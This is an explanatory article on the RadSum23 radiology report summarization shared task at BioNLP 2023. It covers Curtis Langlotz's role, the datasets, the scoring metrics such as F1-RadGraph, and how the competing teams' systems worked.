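# Curtis Langlotz and the BioNLP 2023 Shared Task on Radiology Report Summarization

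## What was the shared task, and what part did Langlotz play in it?

RadSum23 was a 2023 research competition on automatically summarizing radiology reports, held as part of BioNLP, a yearly workshop on language processing for biomedicine. Four Stanford researchers organized it: Jean-Benoit Delbrouck, Maya Varma, Pierre Chambon and Curtis Langlotz. Eleven teams entered AI systems that read the detailed part of a radiology report and wrote its short conclusion. Langlotz, a radiologist and informatics researcher, had by then worked on this problem for at least five years, and he co-authored the papers on the competition's new dataset, ranking score and software platform.

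A shared task is a research competition in which every team works on the same problem, with the same dataset and scoring method. The organizers post the results on a leaderboard, and the teams then usually write papers on how their systems work. The format lets researchers compare methods that would otherwise be tested on different data.

### Findings and impression

A standard radiology report has three sections. The Background gives the type of exam and the reason for it, the Findings describe in detail what the images show, and the Impression states what matters most for the patient's care. According to Delbrouck, Varma and colleagues (2023) in *Overview of the RadSum23 Shared Task on Multi-modal and Multi-anatomical Radiology Report*, the radiologist usually dictates the Findings first and then condenses them into the Impression, with the patient's condition in mind.

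*Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) includes an ankle X-ray report that shows how much the radiologist condenses. The Findings cover bone mineralization, alignment, fractures, joint spaces, fluid and soft tissue, all normal. The Impression is just "normal left ankle radiographs." The word "left" appears only in the Background, and one system in the study wrote "normal right ankle."

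The Impression matters because many doctors read only that section. Zhang and colleagues cite surveys from 1988 and 2011 in which more than half of referring physicians did so. If the radiologist forgets to include a serious finding there, the doctor who ordered the scan may never learn of it. Writing the section is also slow and repetitive, since the radiologist has just dictated the same facts at greater length.

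Companies have since acted on this case for automation. Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) describes a Rad AI product that writes impressions from a radiologist's dictation. Rad AI claims it saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. In the same article, Langlotz compares such tools to the software that drafts notes during clinic visits, which spares the doctor "a blank page."

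### Langlotz and Delbrouck

Langlotz earned a medical degree, a master's degree and a doctorate in medical information science at Stanford. He trained as a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, stayed on its faculty for 20 years and returned to Stanford in 2014, according to *Curtis P. Langlotz, MD, PhD*, a biography from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). He is a past president of RSNA. Stanford HAI's profile *Curtis Langlotz* lists him as professor of radiology, medicine and biomedical data science and as senior associate vice provost for research. He also directs Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI), founded in 2018.

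Langlotz has spent much of his career working on radiology reports. He wrote a guidebook on them for radiologists and other medical professionals, and he led the development of RadLex, a standard vocabulary for radiology. The RadSum23 overview cites a 2009 article he co-wrote on good reporting practice in its explanation of what a standard report contains.

Delbrouck works on AI models for medical images and text. Stanford University lists him as one of two innovators behind a radiology reporting model small enough to run on a phone or tablet.

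### The papers of 2018 and 2020

The work that led to RadSum23 began with the 2018 paper, on which Langlotz is the last of five authors. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to turn radiology findings into impressions automatically. They collected 87,127 X-ray reports from Stanford Hospital, produced between 2000 and 2014 and covering 12 body parts, and trained a neural network to generate the Impression from the Findings.

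The network writes one word at a time. At each step it can either choose a word from its general vocabulary or copy one from the Findings. It computes a probability, p, of choosing from the vocabulary. A word's final probability is p times its probability in the vocabulary, plus (1 − p) times its probability of being the word to copy. Copying helps with anatomical terms and specific observations, while the vocabulary supplies conclusions that don't appear in the Findings, such as "negative study."

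The model's new feature was a separate component that read the Background on its own and passed the result to the writing stage. With it, the model scored 47.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The score was 45.1 without the Background and 44.1 when the Background was pasted in front of the Findings. The model with the separate component was also correct about the ankle.

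A radiologist then compared 100 of the machine's impressions with the human ones, without knowing which was which. The radiologist rated 51 pairs about equal, preferred the machine's in 16 and the human's in 33. This was a good result for a first attempt, although it rests on one radiologist's judgment.

The authors also counted errors in another 100 outputs. They judged 63 to be good summaries, while 24 left out clinically important information and 8 contained something inaccurate or unsupported. Later papers, including one that Langlotz co-wrote, cite this study for the finding that about 30% of the generated summaries contained factual errors. The 2018 error table has no such entry. The figure presumably combines the omissions with the inaccurate or unsupported statements. If so, most of the "errors" were omissions, though these can do as much harm as false statements when a doctor reads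 only the Impression.

Zhang, Merck and colleagues addressed those errors in the next paper, *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (2019), which appeared at a conference in 2020 and again has Langlotz as last author. They argued that the error rate had made such systems "unusable in practice." Part of the problem was how researchers trained and scored them. In the paper's example, the radiologist reports a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and fluid around both lungs. One candidate summary wrongly states that there is no pneumothorax but scores 0.77 on ROUGE-L because nearly all its words match. Another gets both facts right in different words and scores 0.44.

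The remedy was to check facts by program:

1. A labeling program, CheXpert, reads the generated summary and marks which of a fixed list of chest conditions are present.
2. It does the same for the reference impression, the one the radiologist wrote.
3. The factual score, s, is the share of marks that agree. With m conditions on the list, s = (number of matching marks) / m. A missed disease and an invented one cost the same.
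4. The summarizer is then trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries out answers and shifts toward those that earn a higher reward. The reward is a weighted sum, r = λ₁ × ROUGE-L + λ₂ × s, where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between wording and facts.

A third term in the training kept up the usual practice of imitating human text, so that the summaries stayed readable.

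On Stanford chest X-rays, this raised the factual F1 score, which balances missed conditions against false ones, from 55.9 to 64.5. On reports from Rhode Island Hospital, the score rose from 69.3 to 74.8. To the researchers' surprise, a reward for word overlap alone raised the Stanford score to 63.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the change in training method, and the explicit factual reward added a smaller amount.

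The older model's learned tendency to fall back on a safe phrase, "no significant interval change," helps to explain why. On one set of Stanford reports, the phrase appeared in 34% of its outputs. Radiologists used it in 17%, and the retrained model in 24%.

Two radiologists also ranked summaries for 50 reports. In 72% of comparisons, they judged the new model's summaries at least as factually correct as the human-written ones. The authors acknowledged that their method detects when a condition is changed from present to absent but can miss a wrong adjective. CheXpert also covers only conditions seen on chest X-rays, so the same check could not be used for a brain scan.

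### MEDIQA 2021

Radiology report summarization became a shared task in 2021, as one of three medical summarization tracks at MEDIQA 2021, also held at BioNLP. Zhang and Langlotz helped organize MEDIQA 2021 with researchers from the U.S. National Library of Medicine and Amazon, and both co-wrote *Overview of the MEDIQA 2021 Shared Task on Summarization* (Ben Abacha, Mrabet and colleagues, 2021). Fourteen teams entered the radiology track.

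AIcrowd's *MEDIQA 2021* page gives the rules for one such event. Teams signed a data agreement and had one week between the release of the test reports and the deadline. Each team could submit up to ten sets of results, which became official only after it submitted a paper describing its methods.

The organizers used only chest X-rays because they were the most common type of study and the one with public data. They drew the 91,544 training reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one Boston hospital. Half of the 600 test reports came from a public Indiana University collection and half from Stanford, whose reports the teams had not seen. Ben Abacha and colleagues wanted to know whether the systems would still work at a different hospital.

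Many teams scored much lower on the Stanford reports than on the Indiana ones. The official ranking used ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words. The winning team, from Baidu, scored 0.60 on the Indiana reports and 0.28 on the Stanford ones. IBM's team came second overall, but on the Stanford reports it was last of the seven teams that published papers, below two of the organizers' baseline systems. Part of the gap may be because the validation data, which teams use to tune their systems, included Indiana reports but none from Stanford.

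Ranking by ROUGE-2 looks odd after the 2020 paper, which had criticized word-overlap measures like it. The organizers also reported a fact-based score but did not use it for the ranking.

Delbrouck competed in MEDIQA 2021, where his Stanford team, QIAI, finished fourth of those seven. It was also the team that tried giving the summarizer the X-ray images along with the text. In validation, the images helped on the Boston reports but not on the Indiana ones.

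### What the organizers wanted to change

By 2023, the RadSum23 organizers saw two obstacles in the field. Most published results came from private data, so other researchers could not reproduce them or compare systems fairly. Most research also dealt only with chest X-rays.

The first complaint applied to Langlotz's own earlier work. *Toward Expanding the Scope of Radiology Report Summarization to Multiple Anatomies* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the new RadSum23 dataset, cites the 2018 and 2020 studies as examples of results on private data. Langlotz co-authored all three papers.

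The second complaint is a fair description of the field, but it is too broad in its treatment of the 2018 paper. The overview by Delbrouck and colleagues counts that paper among studies confined to chest X-rays, although it covered X-rays of ankles, shoulders, abdomens and more, but no CT or MRI. The restriction to chest X-rays matters partly because their reports are short. In the data that Chen and colleagues assembled, the Findings average 49 words for a chest X-ray and 205 for an MRI of the abdomen, so a system that summarizes the first well may struggle with the second.

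RadSum23 answered with public data that took in CT and MRI scans of several body parts, a fresh set of chest X-ray studies from Stanford, and a ranking by F1-RadGraph, a score meant to reflect factual correctness. The call for participation, ACL's *Shared Task on Radiology Report Summarization (RadSum@BioNLP23)*, announced it as a "new edition" of the task and put the emphasis on images and on factual correctness. (ACL is the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose 2023 conference hosted the workshop.)

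The organizers planned to release the hidden test sets, without the reference impressions, on April 6, 2023. Systems were due on April 26 and papers on May 1. The workshop took place on July 13.

### Who did what

The call lists all four organizers and gives Delbrouck as the contact. Delbrouck is also the first author of the overview, followed by Varma, Chambon and Langlotz. In this field, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. That fits what is known of Delbrouck and Langlotz, but the convention doesn't show what either of them did here. Neither the call nor the overview records who prepared the data, ran the scoring or chose the rules, so no particular decision in RadSum23 can safely be credited to Langlotz.

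His part in the groundwork is easier to document:

- **The dataset.** Langlotz is fourth of the five authors of the paper by Chen and colleagues. A note there marks Chen, Varma and Delbrouck as equal contributors.
- **The ranking score.** He is last author, with Delbrouck first, of the 2022 paper that introduced F1-RadGraph. He also co-wrote the 2021 paper on RadGraph, the annotated collection of reports on which the score depends.
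- **The platform.** The competition ran on ViLMedic, a software library for research that combines medical images and text, which also hosts AI competitions. All four organizers are among the nine authors of Delbrouck, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *ViLMedic*, again with Delbrouck first and Langlotz last.
- **Patient privacy.** He is last author, with Chambon first, of the paper on the method that removed identifying details from the Stanford test reports.

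One team on the RadSum23 leaderboard was named "aimi," the acronym of the center Langlotz directs. The overview does not describe that team's system or list its members, so it is unclear whether colleagues of the organizers were competing.

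## What did systems have to do, and how were they scored?

*RadAdapt* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study on the RadSum23 data, includes a head CT report that shows how Findings are condensed into an Impression. The Findings describe a large stroke on the left side of the brain, swelling, a midline shift of at least 6 mm, changes in the brain's fluid-filled chambers and fluid in the sinuses. They also report no sign of bleeding. The radiologist's Impression keeps the stroke, the pressure on the brain, the shift and the absence of bleeding, but leaves out the changes in the chambers and the sinus fluid.

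The organizers' data paired Findings with Impressions but left out the Background, the section that had helped the 2018 model name the correct ankle. Without it, systems could not produce parts of some reference impressions. Radiologists who reviewed summaries for Van Veen and colleagues noticed that the reference occasionally contained information missing from the Findings.

### The two tracks

Teams could enter one or both of two tracks. The MIMIC-III track used only the text of reports on CT and MRI scans of several body parts. The chest X-ray track provided the images as well as the text.

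| | MIMIC-III track | Chest X-ray track |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Findings | Findings and X-ray images |
| Training | 59,320 reports | 125,417 studies |
| Validation | 7,413 | 991 |
| Public test set | 6,526 | 1,624 |
| Hidden test set | 6,531 | 1,000, from Stanford |

Systems could use the X-rays but did not have to, according to one competing team's paper, *KU-DMIS-MSRA at RadSum23* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Teams could also train on outside data, according to another team's paper, *e-Health CSIRO at RadSum23* (Nicolson, Dowling and Koopman, 2023).

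### The MIMIC-III data

MIMIC-III contains the records of more than 40,000 patients who stayed in critical care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The organizers had to locate the Findings section before they could use these reports, because radiologists do not always label it "Findings". In a head CT report, the heading may be "head ct", "non-contrast head ct" or "cta head". With a radiologist's help, Chen and colleagues compiled 537 headings that can introduce the section.

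They also dropped reports that covered several studies at once, since the Impression in such a report mixes conclusions from different scans. Chest X-rays stayed out because MIMIC-CXR already covered them. The result was a collection of 11 modality-anatomy pairs, which Chen and colleagues combined with the MIMIC-CXR reports under the name MIMIC-RRS. Van Veen and colleagues give the number of MIMIC-III reports for each pair:

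| Modality-anatomy pair | Total | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT head | 31,403 | 25,122 | 3,140 | 3,141 |
| CT abdomen and pelvis | 15,990 | 12,792 | 1,599 | 1,599 |
| CT chest | 12,787 | 10,229 | 1,278 | 1,280 |
| MR head | 7,314 | 5,851 | 731 | 732 |
| CT spine | 5,518 | 4,414 | 551 | 553 |
| CT neck | 1,141 | 912 | 114 | 115 |
| MR spine | 2,822 | 0 | 0 | 2,822 |
| CT sinus | 1,268 | 0 | 0 | 1,268 |
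| MR abdomen | 1,062 | 0 | 0 | 1,062 |
| MR pelvis | 254 | 0 | 0 | 254 |
| MR neck | 231 | 0 | 0 | 231 |

(MR is short for magnetic resonance, the technique behind an MRI scan. Published totals for the dataset differ: the overview gives 79,779 reports and these figures add up to 79,790, a gap of exactly one report per pair.)

Five pairs of scan type and body part appear only in the test data, where they account for 5,637 of the 13,057 reports, or about 43%. The organizers chose them to test how systems handle unfamiliar material. Four are MRI scans of body parts that appear in the training data only as CT scans. The fifth, CT sinus, is the only one whose body part is missing from the training data. Head CT makes up 42% of the training reports but only 24% of the test reports.

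ACL's call for participation mentions six modalities and anatomies, matching the number of pairs in the training data. Chen and colleagues first list CT neck among the test-only pairs, but later in the same paper they assign it to training, as in the table above.

Despite this mixture, the organizers published a single pooled score per system for each test set, although scores vary widely between pairs of scan type and body part. Chen and colleagues trained the general-purpose language model BART separately on each pair, and the larger version's F1-RadGraph score ranged from 15.9 on CT abdomen and pelvis to 38.3 on CT spine. A model that Van Veen and colleagues trained on head CT alone scored 35.1 on head CT, 27.4 on head MRI and 16.3 on CT scans of other body parts, so changing the body part lowered the score more than changing the type of scan. Two systems with the same pooled score could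 therefore have different strengths. The overview also doesn't break down the public and hidden halves of the test data by pair, so the 43% applies only to the two halves together.

Teams could in principle have looked up the impressions in the hidden half of the MIMIC-III data. Any researcher can obtain MIMIC-III by completing a course on protecting research participants and signing a data use agreement, and the organizers released the code that rebuilds the summarization dataset from it. Nothing in the overview suggests that any team did this, but a language model can also be accidentally trained on test reports before the task. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded several clinical language models that had been trained on MIMIC-III text from their experiments.

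### The Stanford test set

The hidden set for the chest X-ray track gave teams a harder test of whether their systems would work at another hospital. On the leaderboard, the organizers labelled it "MIMIC-CXR hidden test-set", which suggests Boston reports. Kim and colleagues and Nicolson and colleagues both identify the source as CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. (The labeling program in the 2020 paper has the same name.)

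The Stanford reports differ from the Boston ones in length and in how identifying details were hidden. Nicolson and colleagues found that the Findings average 68 words in the Stanford test set and 48 in the MIMIC-CXR training data. In MIMIC-CXR, three underscores replace each name, date or other identifying detail. For the Stanford set, the organizers used a method called "hide in plain sight", which substitutes realistic invented details, so a reader cannot easily tell a real name the software missed from the fake ones.

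Stanford has since released many of these reports in *CheXpert Plus*, which Stanford AIMI's page describes as 223,462 pairs of reports and chest X-rays from 64,725 patients. If the release includes the 1,000 test studies, their reference impressions are now public, and newer models may have trained on them.

### Four of the five scores

The organizers calculated five scores and ranked the teams by one, F1-RadGraph. All five compare the generated impression only with the reference impression, not with the Findings or the images. A system can therefore lose points for including a true statement that the radiologist left out.

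BLEU and ROUGE-L measure shared wording. BLEU calculates the share of single words in the generated text that also appear in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares. ROUGE-L, the measure from the 2018 and 2020 papers, is based on the longest shared sequence of words.

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model called BERT converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the score depends on how close the numbers from the two texts are, so a synonym can count as a near match. BERTScores from separate papers are not safe to compare because they depend on the settings. Van Veen and colleagues report BERTScores of about 90 on MIMIC-III reports, while the highest on the RadSum23 leaderboard for those reports is 57, even though the other scores are fairly close. The gap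 probably comes from a different scale.

The remaining two are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of items in the generated text that match the reference. Recall (R) is the share of items in the reference that the generated text matches. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a system gains little by listing every possible disease or by mentioning only the most obvious one.

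For F1-CheXbert, the items are chest conditions. A trained model, CheXbert, marks them, much as the labeling program did in the 2020 paper. The model covers 14 observations, but the organizers counted only five, to match earlier work:

- atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung
- cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart
- consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung
- edema, here a build-up of fluid in the lungs
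- pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall

According to Nicolson and colleagues, the score pools the marks for all five conditions before calculating F1, so common conditions count more than rare ones.

Like the 2020 check, F1-CheXbert works only for chest X-rays, so the organizers left its column blank for the MIMIC-III track. They needed a ranking score that didn't depend on a fixed list of chest conditions.

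### F1-RadGraph

F1-RadGraph grew out of a set of annotated reports. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, had three experienced radiologists mark up 500 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR. The radiologists marked 14,579 entities, each of them a word or a few adjacent words, and gave each entity one of four labels:

- anatomy, such as "lung"
- observation, definitely present
- observation, uncertain
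- observation, definitely absent

They also marked 10,889 relations, which are one-way links between entities. An observation can be "located at" a body part or "suggestive of" another observation, and one entity can "modify" another of the same kind. Jain and colleagues adapted the scheme from one that Langlotz and Lee Meininger published in 2000. The older scheme had separate labels for modifiers, whereas in RadGraph a descriptive word such as "increased" is an observation with a link to the word it describes.

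Jain and colleagues then trained a model to add the same marks to new reports. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, used that model to build the score:

1. The model marks the entities and relations in the generated impression and in the reference impression.
2. A program turns each entity into a triplet: the entity, its label, and a 1 or 0 for whether it has a relation.
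3. Precision is the number of triplets that the two texts share, divided by the number in the generated text. Recall is the same number divided by the number in the reference.
4. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The written definition doesn't make clear that an entity gets a 1 only if a relation starts from it. In the 2022 paper's example, "opacity" gets a 1 because it links to "lobe", but "lobe" gets a 0 even though three other words link to it.

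Suppose the reference impression is "small left pleural effusion" and a system writes "small right pleural effusion". Each text has four one-word entities. "Small" modifies "effusion", "left" or "right" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural".

| Reference triplet | Generated triplet | Match |
|---|---|---|
| small, observation present, 1 | small, observation present, 1 | Yes |
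| left, anatomy, 1 | right, anatomy, 1 | No |
| pleural, anatomy, 0 | pleural, anatomy, 0 | Yes |
| effusion, observation present, 1 | effusion, observation present, 1 | Yes |

Three of the four triplets match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 75%, even though the summary places the fluid on the wrong side of the chest. ROUGE-L is also 75%, because three of the four words match in order. F1-CheXbert has no label for left or right, so the two texts get a perfect score.

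The labels lower the score when a system confuses a present finding with an absent one. If the reference is "no pleural effusion" and the system writes "pleural effusion", the word "effusion" has a different label in each text, so only "pleural" matches and the score drops to 50%.

The 2022 paper has two other versions of the score. One ignores relations, and the other is stricter, also requiring the type of relation and the linked word to match. All three give 75% for the effusion example, since the texts differ only in the word for the side. RadSum23 used the middle version. In the 2022 experiments, which generated Findings from X-ray images, systems trained to maximize the middle version did better on most measures than those trained on the strict one. Delbrouck and colleagues suspected that the strict version was too harsh to learn from, since only 20.4% of the generated relations counted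 as correct under it, compared with 38.7% under the middle version.

Every F1-RadGraph score also depends on how accurately the model annotates the text. Jain and colleagues compared its annotations with those of radiologists on chest X-ray reports. Averaged over the labels, its F1 for entities was 0.89 out of 1 on Boston reports and 0.86 on Stanford ones, and its F1 for relations was 0.78 and 0.69. Radiologists also had trouble with the Stanford reports: two who annotated the same ones scored only 0.70 against each other on relations. Some phrases, such as "right greater than left pleural effusions", have no single correct annotation under the scheme. The middle version of F1-RadGraph reduces this problem because it ignores which entity a relation points to.

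The MIMIC-III track included CT and MRI reports, which the model had not been trained on. Chen and colleagues asked one radiologist to check its annotations on these new types of scan, and the radiologist found them correct. They acknowledged that this check was subjective and not systematic. A year after the competition, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2024), in *RadGraph-XL*, tested the original model on a set that included chest CT, abdominal CT and brain MRI reports. Its F1 was 0.74 for entities and 0.45 for relations, while a new model trained on those types of scan reached 0.86 and 0.69. The ranking on the MIMIC-III track was therefore based on noisier annotations than the ranking on chest X-rays.

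## Which systems did best, and how did they work?

Siemens Healthineers, a medical technology company, won the MIMIC-III track under the team name shs-nlp. The team ku-dmis-msra, from Korea University, Microsoft Research Asia and other institutions, placed first on the Stanford chest X-rays. The team utsa-nlp, three researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio, came second in both tracks. The table gives the F1-RadGraph scores that Delbrouck and colleagues published for the two hidden test sets, with each team's place in brackets.

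| Team | Institution | MIMIC-III | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| shs-nlp | Siemens Healthineers | 36.94 (1) | 38.40 (4) |
| utsa-nlp | University of Texas at San Antonio | 36.31 (2) | 42.86 (2) |
| aimi | not stated | 35.12 (3) | 32.05 (5) |
| sinai | University of Jaén | 33.96 (4) | – |
| knowlab | University College London, University of Trento | 33.39 (5) | 39.98 (3) |
| nav-nlp | Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee | 33.37 (6) | – |
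| elirf | Universitat Politècnica de València | 32.58 (7) | – |
| ku-dmis-msra | Korea University, Microsoft Research Asia and others | – | 43.20 (1) |
| iuteam1 | not stated | – | 27.35 (6) |
| e-health csiro | CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | – | 23.86 (7) |
| nlpaueb | not stated | – | 23.26 (8) |

Eight of the teams published papers on their systems. Delbrouck and colleagues do not describe the other three.

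### Training on more reports

The Siemens system, RadBloomz, used only text. According to Karn, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *shs-nlp at RadSum23*, it went through three rounds of training, all with the same exercise of predicting the next word:

1. The starting point was Bloom, a multilingual language model trained on general text. The team used a version with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.
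2. Other researchers had already trained Bloom on many language tasks written out as instructions. They called the result Bloomz.
3. The Siemens team continued the training on radiology reports from MIMIC-IV, a newer relative of MIMIC-III. From 2.3 million reports they kept 1.4 million, all fairly short and with both a Findings section and an Impression. (Some of these may overlap with the test reports.)

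RadBloomz summarizes a new report by treating the Findings as the beginning of a text and continuing it. Karn and colleagues call this "zero-shot" because they did not train the model on the competition's own pairs of Findings and Impressions. The label is generous, since the model had already trained on 1.4 million such pairs from another collection in the third round.

Karn and colleagues also tried the usual extra step of training the model on the competition's MIMIC-III pairs. On the public MIMIC-III test set, F1-RadGraph fell from 34.93 to 31.12, although ROUGE-L rose from 33.93 to 35.25. They concluded that the extra step is unnecessary. However, they trained only the last of the model's 30 layers, so training all of them might have produced a different result.

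RadBloomz only narrowly beat much simpler systems. In *nav-nlp at RadSum23*, Kancharla, Macharla and colleagues (2023) trained the smaller "base" version of BART on the MIMIC-III pairs and scored 33.37, within four points of the winner. T5, another general-purpose model that turns one text into another, scored 32.39 with the same training.

Earlier training on biomedical papers helped a little. *KnowLab at RadSum23* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared BART and T5 with BioBART and SciFive, versions of the same two models with extra training on such papers. On the hidden MIMIC-III set, BioBART scored 33.39 to BART's 33.22, and SciFive scored 33.03 to T5's 32.06. In *SINAI at RadSum23* (Chizhikova, Díaz Galiano and colleagues, 2023), SciFive scored 33.96 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, scored 33.71.

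Training on hospital text seems to help more than training on journal text. In the follow-up study by Van Veen and colleagues, including Langlotz and Delbrouck, T5 scored 35.2 on MIMIC-III reports. SciFive, which had extra training on journal text, scored 36.1, and Clinical-T5, which had extra training on hospital notes, scored 38.2. A larger Clinical-T5 scored 40.8, above RadBloomz's winning score, with about a tenth as many parameters, but the test sets were not identical. Clinical-T5's training text also came partly from MIMIC-III itself.

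Ahuir, Segarra and Hurtado (2023), in *ELiRF-VRAIN at BioNLP Task 1B*, spent 12 days training BART on hospital notes, radiology reports and medical Wikipedia articles, but their system came last in the MIMIC-III track. They blame the length of its summaries. Radiologists write a few words for some reports and a long list for others, but most of the system's impressions were of similar length. When Ahuir and colleagues cut each impression to the number of sentences in the reference, the system's F1-RadGraph precision rose from 30.40 to 34.05, and its recall fell by slightly less, from 37.43 to 34.14. A system in real use could not do this, because it would have no reference.

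### Using the X-rays

The top two teams in the chest X-ray track used the images in different ways.

CheXOFA, the system from ku-dmis-msra, processes the X-ray and the Findings together. Kim and colleagues built it in these steps:

1. They started with OFA ("One For All"), a general model for tasks that involve images and text, such as writing captions.
2. They trained it on MIMIC-CXR to write the Findings from the X-ray alone.
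3. They then trained it to write the Impression from the Findings and the X-ray. The model divides the image into patches, converts each patch into numbers and joins these to the numbers that represent the words.
4. They trained another version that first names the diseases present and then writes an Impression to fit them.
5. For each test report, several trained models write an Impression, and a program selects one.
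6. CheXbert, the labeling model behind F1-CheXbert, marks the conditions in the selected text. If its marks differ from the diseases predicted by the model from step 4, the system uses that model's Impression instead.

The last step compares one model's output with another model's prediction, so it can replace a correct summary with a wrong one. On balance it helped slightly. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of each part on the public Boston test set:

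| Version of CheXOFA | F1-RadGraph | F1-CheXbert |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.96 | 76.29 |
| Without the disease check | 50.14 | 75.98 |
| Single model, text and images | 48.16 | 75.67 |
| Single model, text only | 47.78 | 73.59 |
| Without the training in step 2 | 45.73 | 73.67 |

Adding the images raised F1-RadGraph by 0.38 points, from 47.78 to 48.16, and F1-CheXbert by 2.08, from 73.59 to 75.67. This suggests that the images helped with the five main chest conditions and made little difference to the rest of the summary.

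The San Antonio system uses the images only to look up a similar case. Wang, Zhao and Rios (2023, *UTSA-NLP at RadSum23*) first trained a model to turn a study's X-rays and Findings into a single list of numbers. For a new study, the system compares the study's list with those of all the training studies and retrieves the closest match. A text-only model then receives the retrieved Findings, the retrieved Impression and the new Findings, in that order, so it can draw on a radiologist's summary of a similar case when it writes the new Impression.

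On the Boston test set, one model with this retrieval step scored 49.49 on F1-RadGraph, against 48.76 for a text-only version. Feeding the images directly into the summarizer lowered the score to 45.30, and a version with images alone scored 17.81. The gain of 0.73 from retrieval may come as much from the extra text as from the images, since the text-only version had neither. Retrieval also lowered F1-CheXbert slightly, from 76.33 to 75.97, although images had raised it in CheXOFA. Neither team reports repeated training runs, so differences this small could be chance.

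Wu and colleagues came third on the Stanford set without using the images. They trained T5 first on the MIMIC-III reports, then on the chest X-ray reports. They credit the two stages for the result, because a baseline trained only on chest X-ray reports scored 37.38 on the Stanford set, compared with 39.98 for their system. On the Boston set, the same baseline scored 29.51 and their system 48.04. That baseline looks too low to be a fair comparison, because Kim and colleagues got 45.73 from a general model with no earlier training on medical data.

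### Using the ranking score inside the systems

Both top chest X-ray teams used F1-RadGraph to choose among candidate summaries. The reference summary was hidden, so they compared the candidates with one another. Kim and colleagues took this approach from the winning system at MEDIQA 2021.

Suppose three models write impressions A, B and C. The F1-RadGraph score is 60 between A and B, 40 between A and C, and 50 between B and C. A averages 50, B 55 and C 45, so the program picks B. If every candidate is a reasonable guess at what the radiologist wrote, the one that agrees most with the others is likely to score well against the reference.

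Wang and colleagues added a term for agreement with the Findings:

f(pᵢ) = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ sim(pᵢ, pₖ) + λ × sim(pᵢ, x)

Here pᵢ is the candidate, N is the number of candidates, the sum runs over all the other candidates pₖ, and x is the Findings. The function sim is F1-RadGraph, and λ is the weight given to agreement with the Findings.

For chest X-rays, they chose from nine candidates written by seven models. The ensemble scored 42.86 on the Stanford set. Their best single model with a reported Stanford score reached 38.54, which would have put the team third, just ahead of shs-nlp. In CheXOFA, selection added about two points on the Boston set. Selection therefore contributed more than the images did in both systems.

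The San Antonio ensemble selected summaries by the ranking score, but its other scores rose too. This matters because selecting by a score could in principle raise it without improving the summaries. On the Stanford reports, the ensemble beat the single model by 16.33 to 11.71 on BLEU and by 69.41 to 65.20 on F1-CheXbert. One of the extra candidates came from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that the team prompted with worked examples instead of training it on the task. Leaving Alpaca out would have raised the ensemble's score on the Boston reports from 51.84 to 52.23, but the team ran out of time to test every combination before the deadline.

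Nicolson and colleagues, the CSIRO team, used F1-RadGraph as a training reward. They adapted a system that writes reports from X-rays and first trained it in the usual way, to imitate human impressions. They then had it write two impressions for each study, one by always choosing the most likely next word and one by choosing words partly at random. Training made the words in the random version more likely in future if it scored higher than the other version, and less likely if it scored lower.

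This raised the system's score from 42.2 to 44.3 in Boston and from 20.3 to 23.9 at Stanford, but CSIRO still came seventh of eight. This is probably because the part of its system that writes text started from random values, while the other seven teams with papers started from models already trained on large amounts of text.

Chizhikova and colleagues also tried F1-RadGraph as a reward, using a different method, proximal policy optimization, but Flan-T5's score on the hidden MIMIC-III set fell from 33.71 to 32.48, and its BLEU score fell from 17.1 to 13.5. To fit the training onto their hardware, they made the model share all its layers with the fixed copy that keeps it from drifting too far, and they suspect this stopped it from improving. They also suggest that the method may not suit this reward, or that T5 itself may be the problem.

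### Lower scores at Stanford

Seven teams appear on both the Boston and the Stanford chest X-ray leaderboards, and all seven scored lower at Stanford:

| Team | Boston | Stanford | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ku-dmis-msra | 50.96 | 43.20 | 7.8 |
| knowlab | 48.04 | 39.98 | 8.1 |
| utsa-nlp | 51.84 | 42.86 | 9.0 |
| shs-nlp | 49.00 | 38.40 | 10.6 |
| iuteam1 | 39.48 | 27.35 | 12.1 |
| nlpaueb | 36.92 | 23.26 | 13.7 |
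| e-health csiro | 44.95 | 23.86 | 21.1 |

A team's two entries may come from different submissions, so some of these drops compare different models. The model behind CSIRO's Boston entry scored 20.3 at Stanford, a drop of nearly 25 points. The model behind its Stanford entry scored 44.3 in Boston and dropped about 20 points at Stanford. Knowlab used the same model for both entries.

In the MIMIC-III track, where both test sets came from the same hospital, every team scored higher on the hidden set than on the public one, most of them by one or two points, so secrecy alone does not explain the drop. The comparison is rough because the two sets may contain different mixes of scans. The papers also conflict on what the public set contained. Chizhikova and colleagues state that it had no MRI scans of the spine, but Karn and colleagues discuss one from it.

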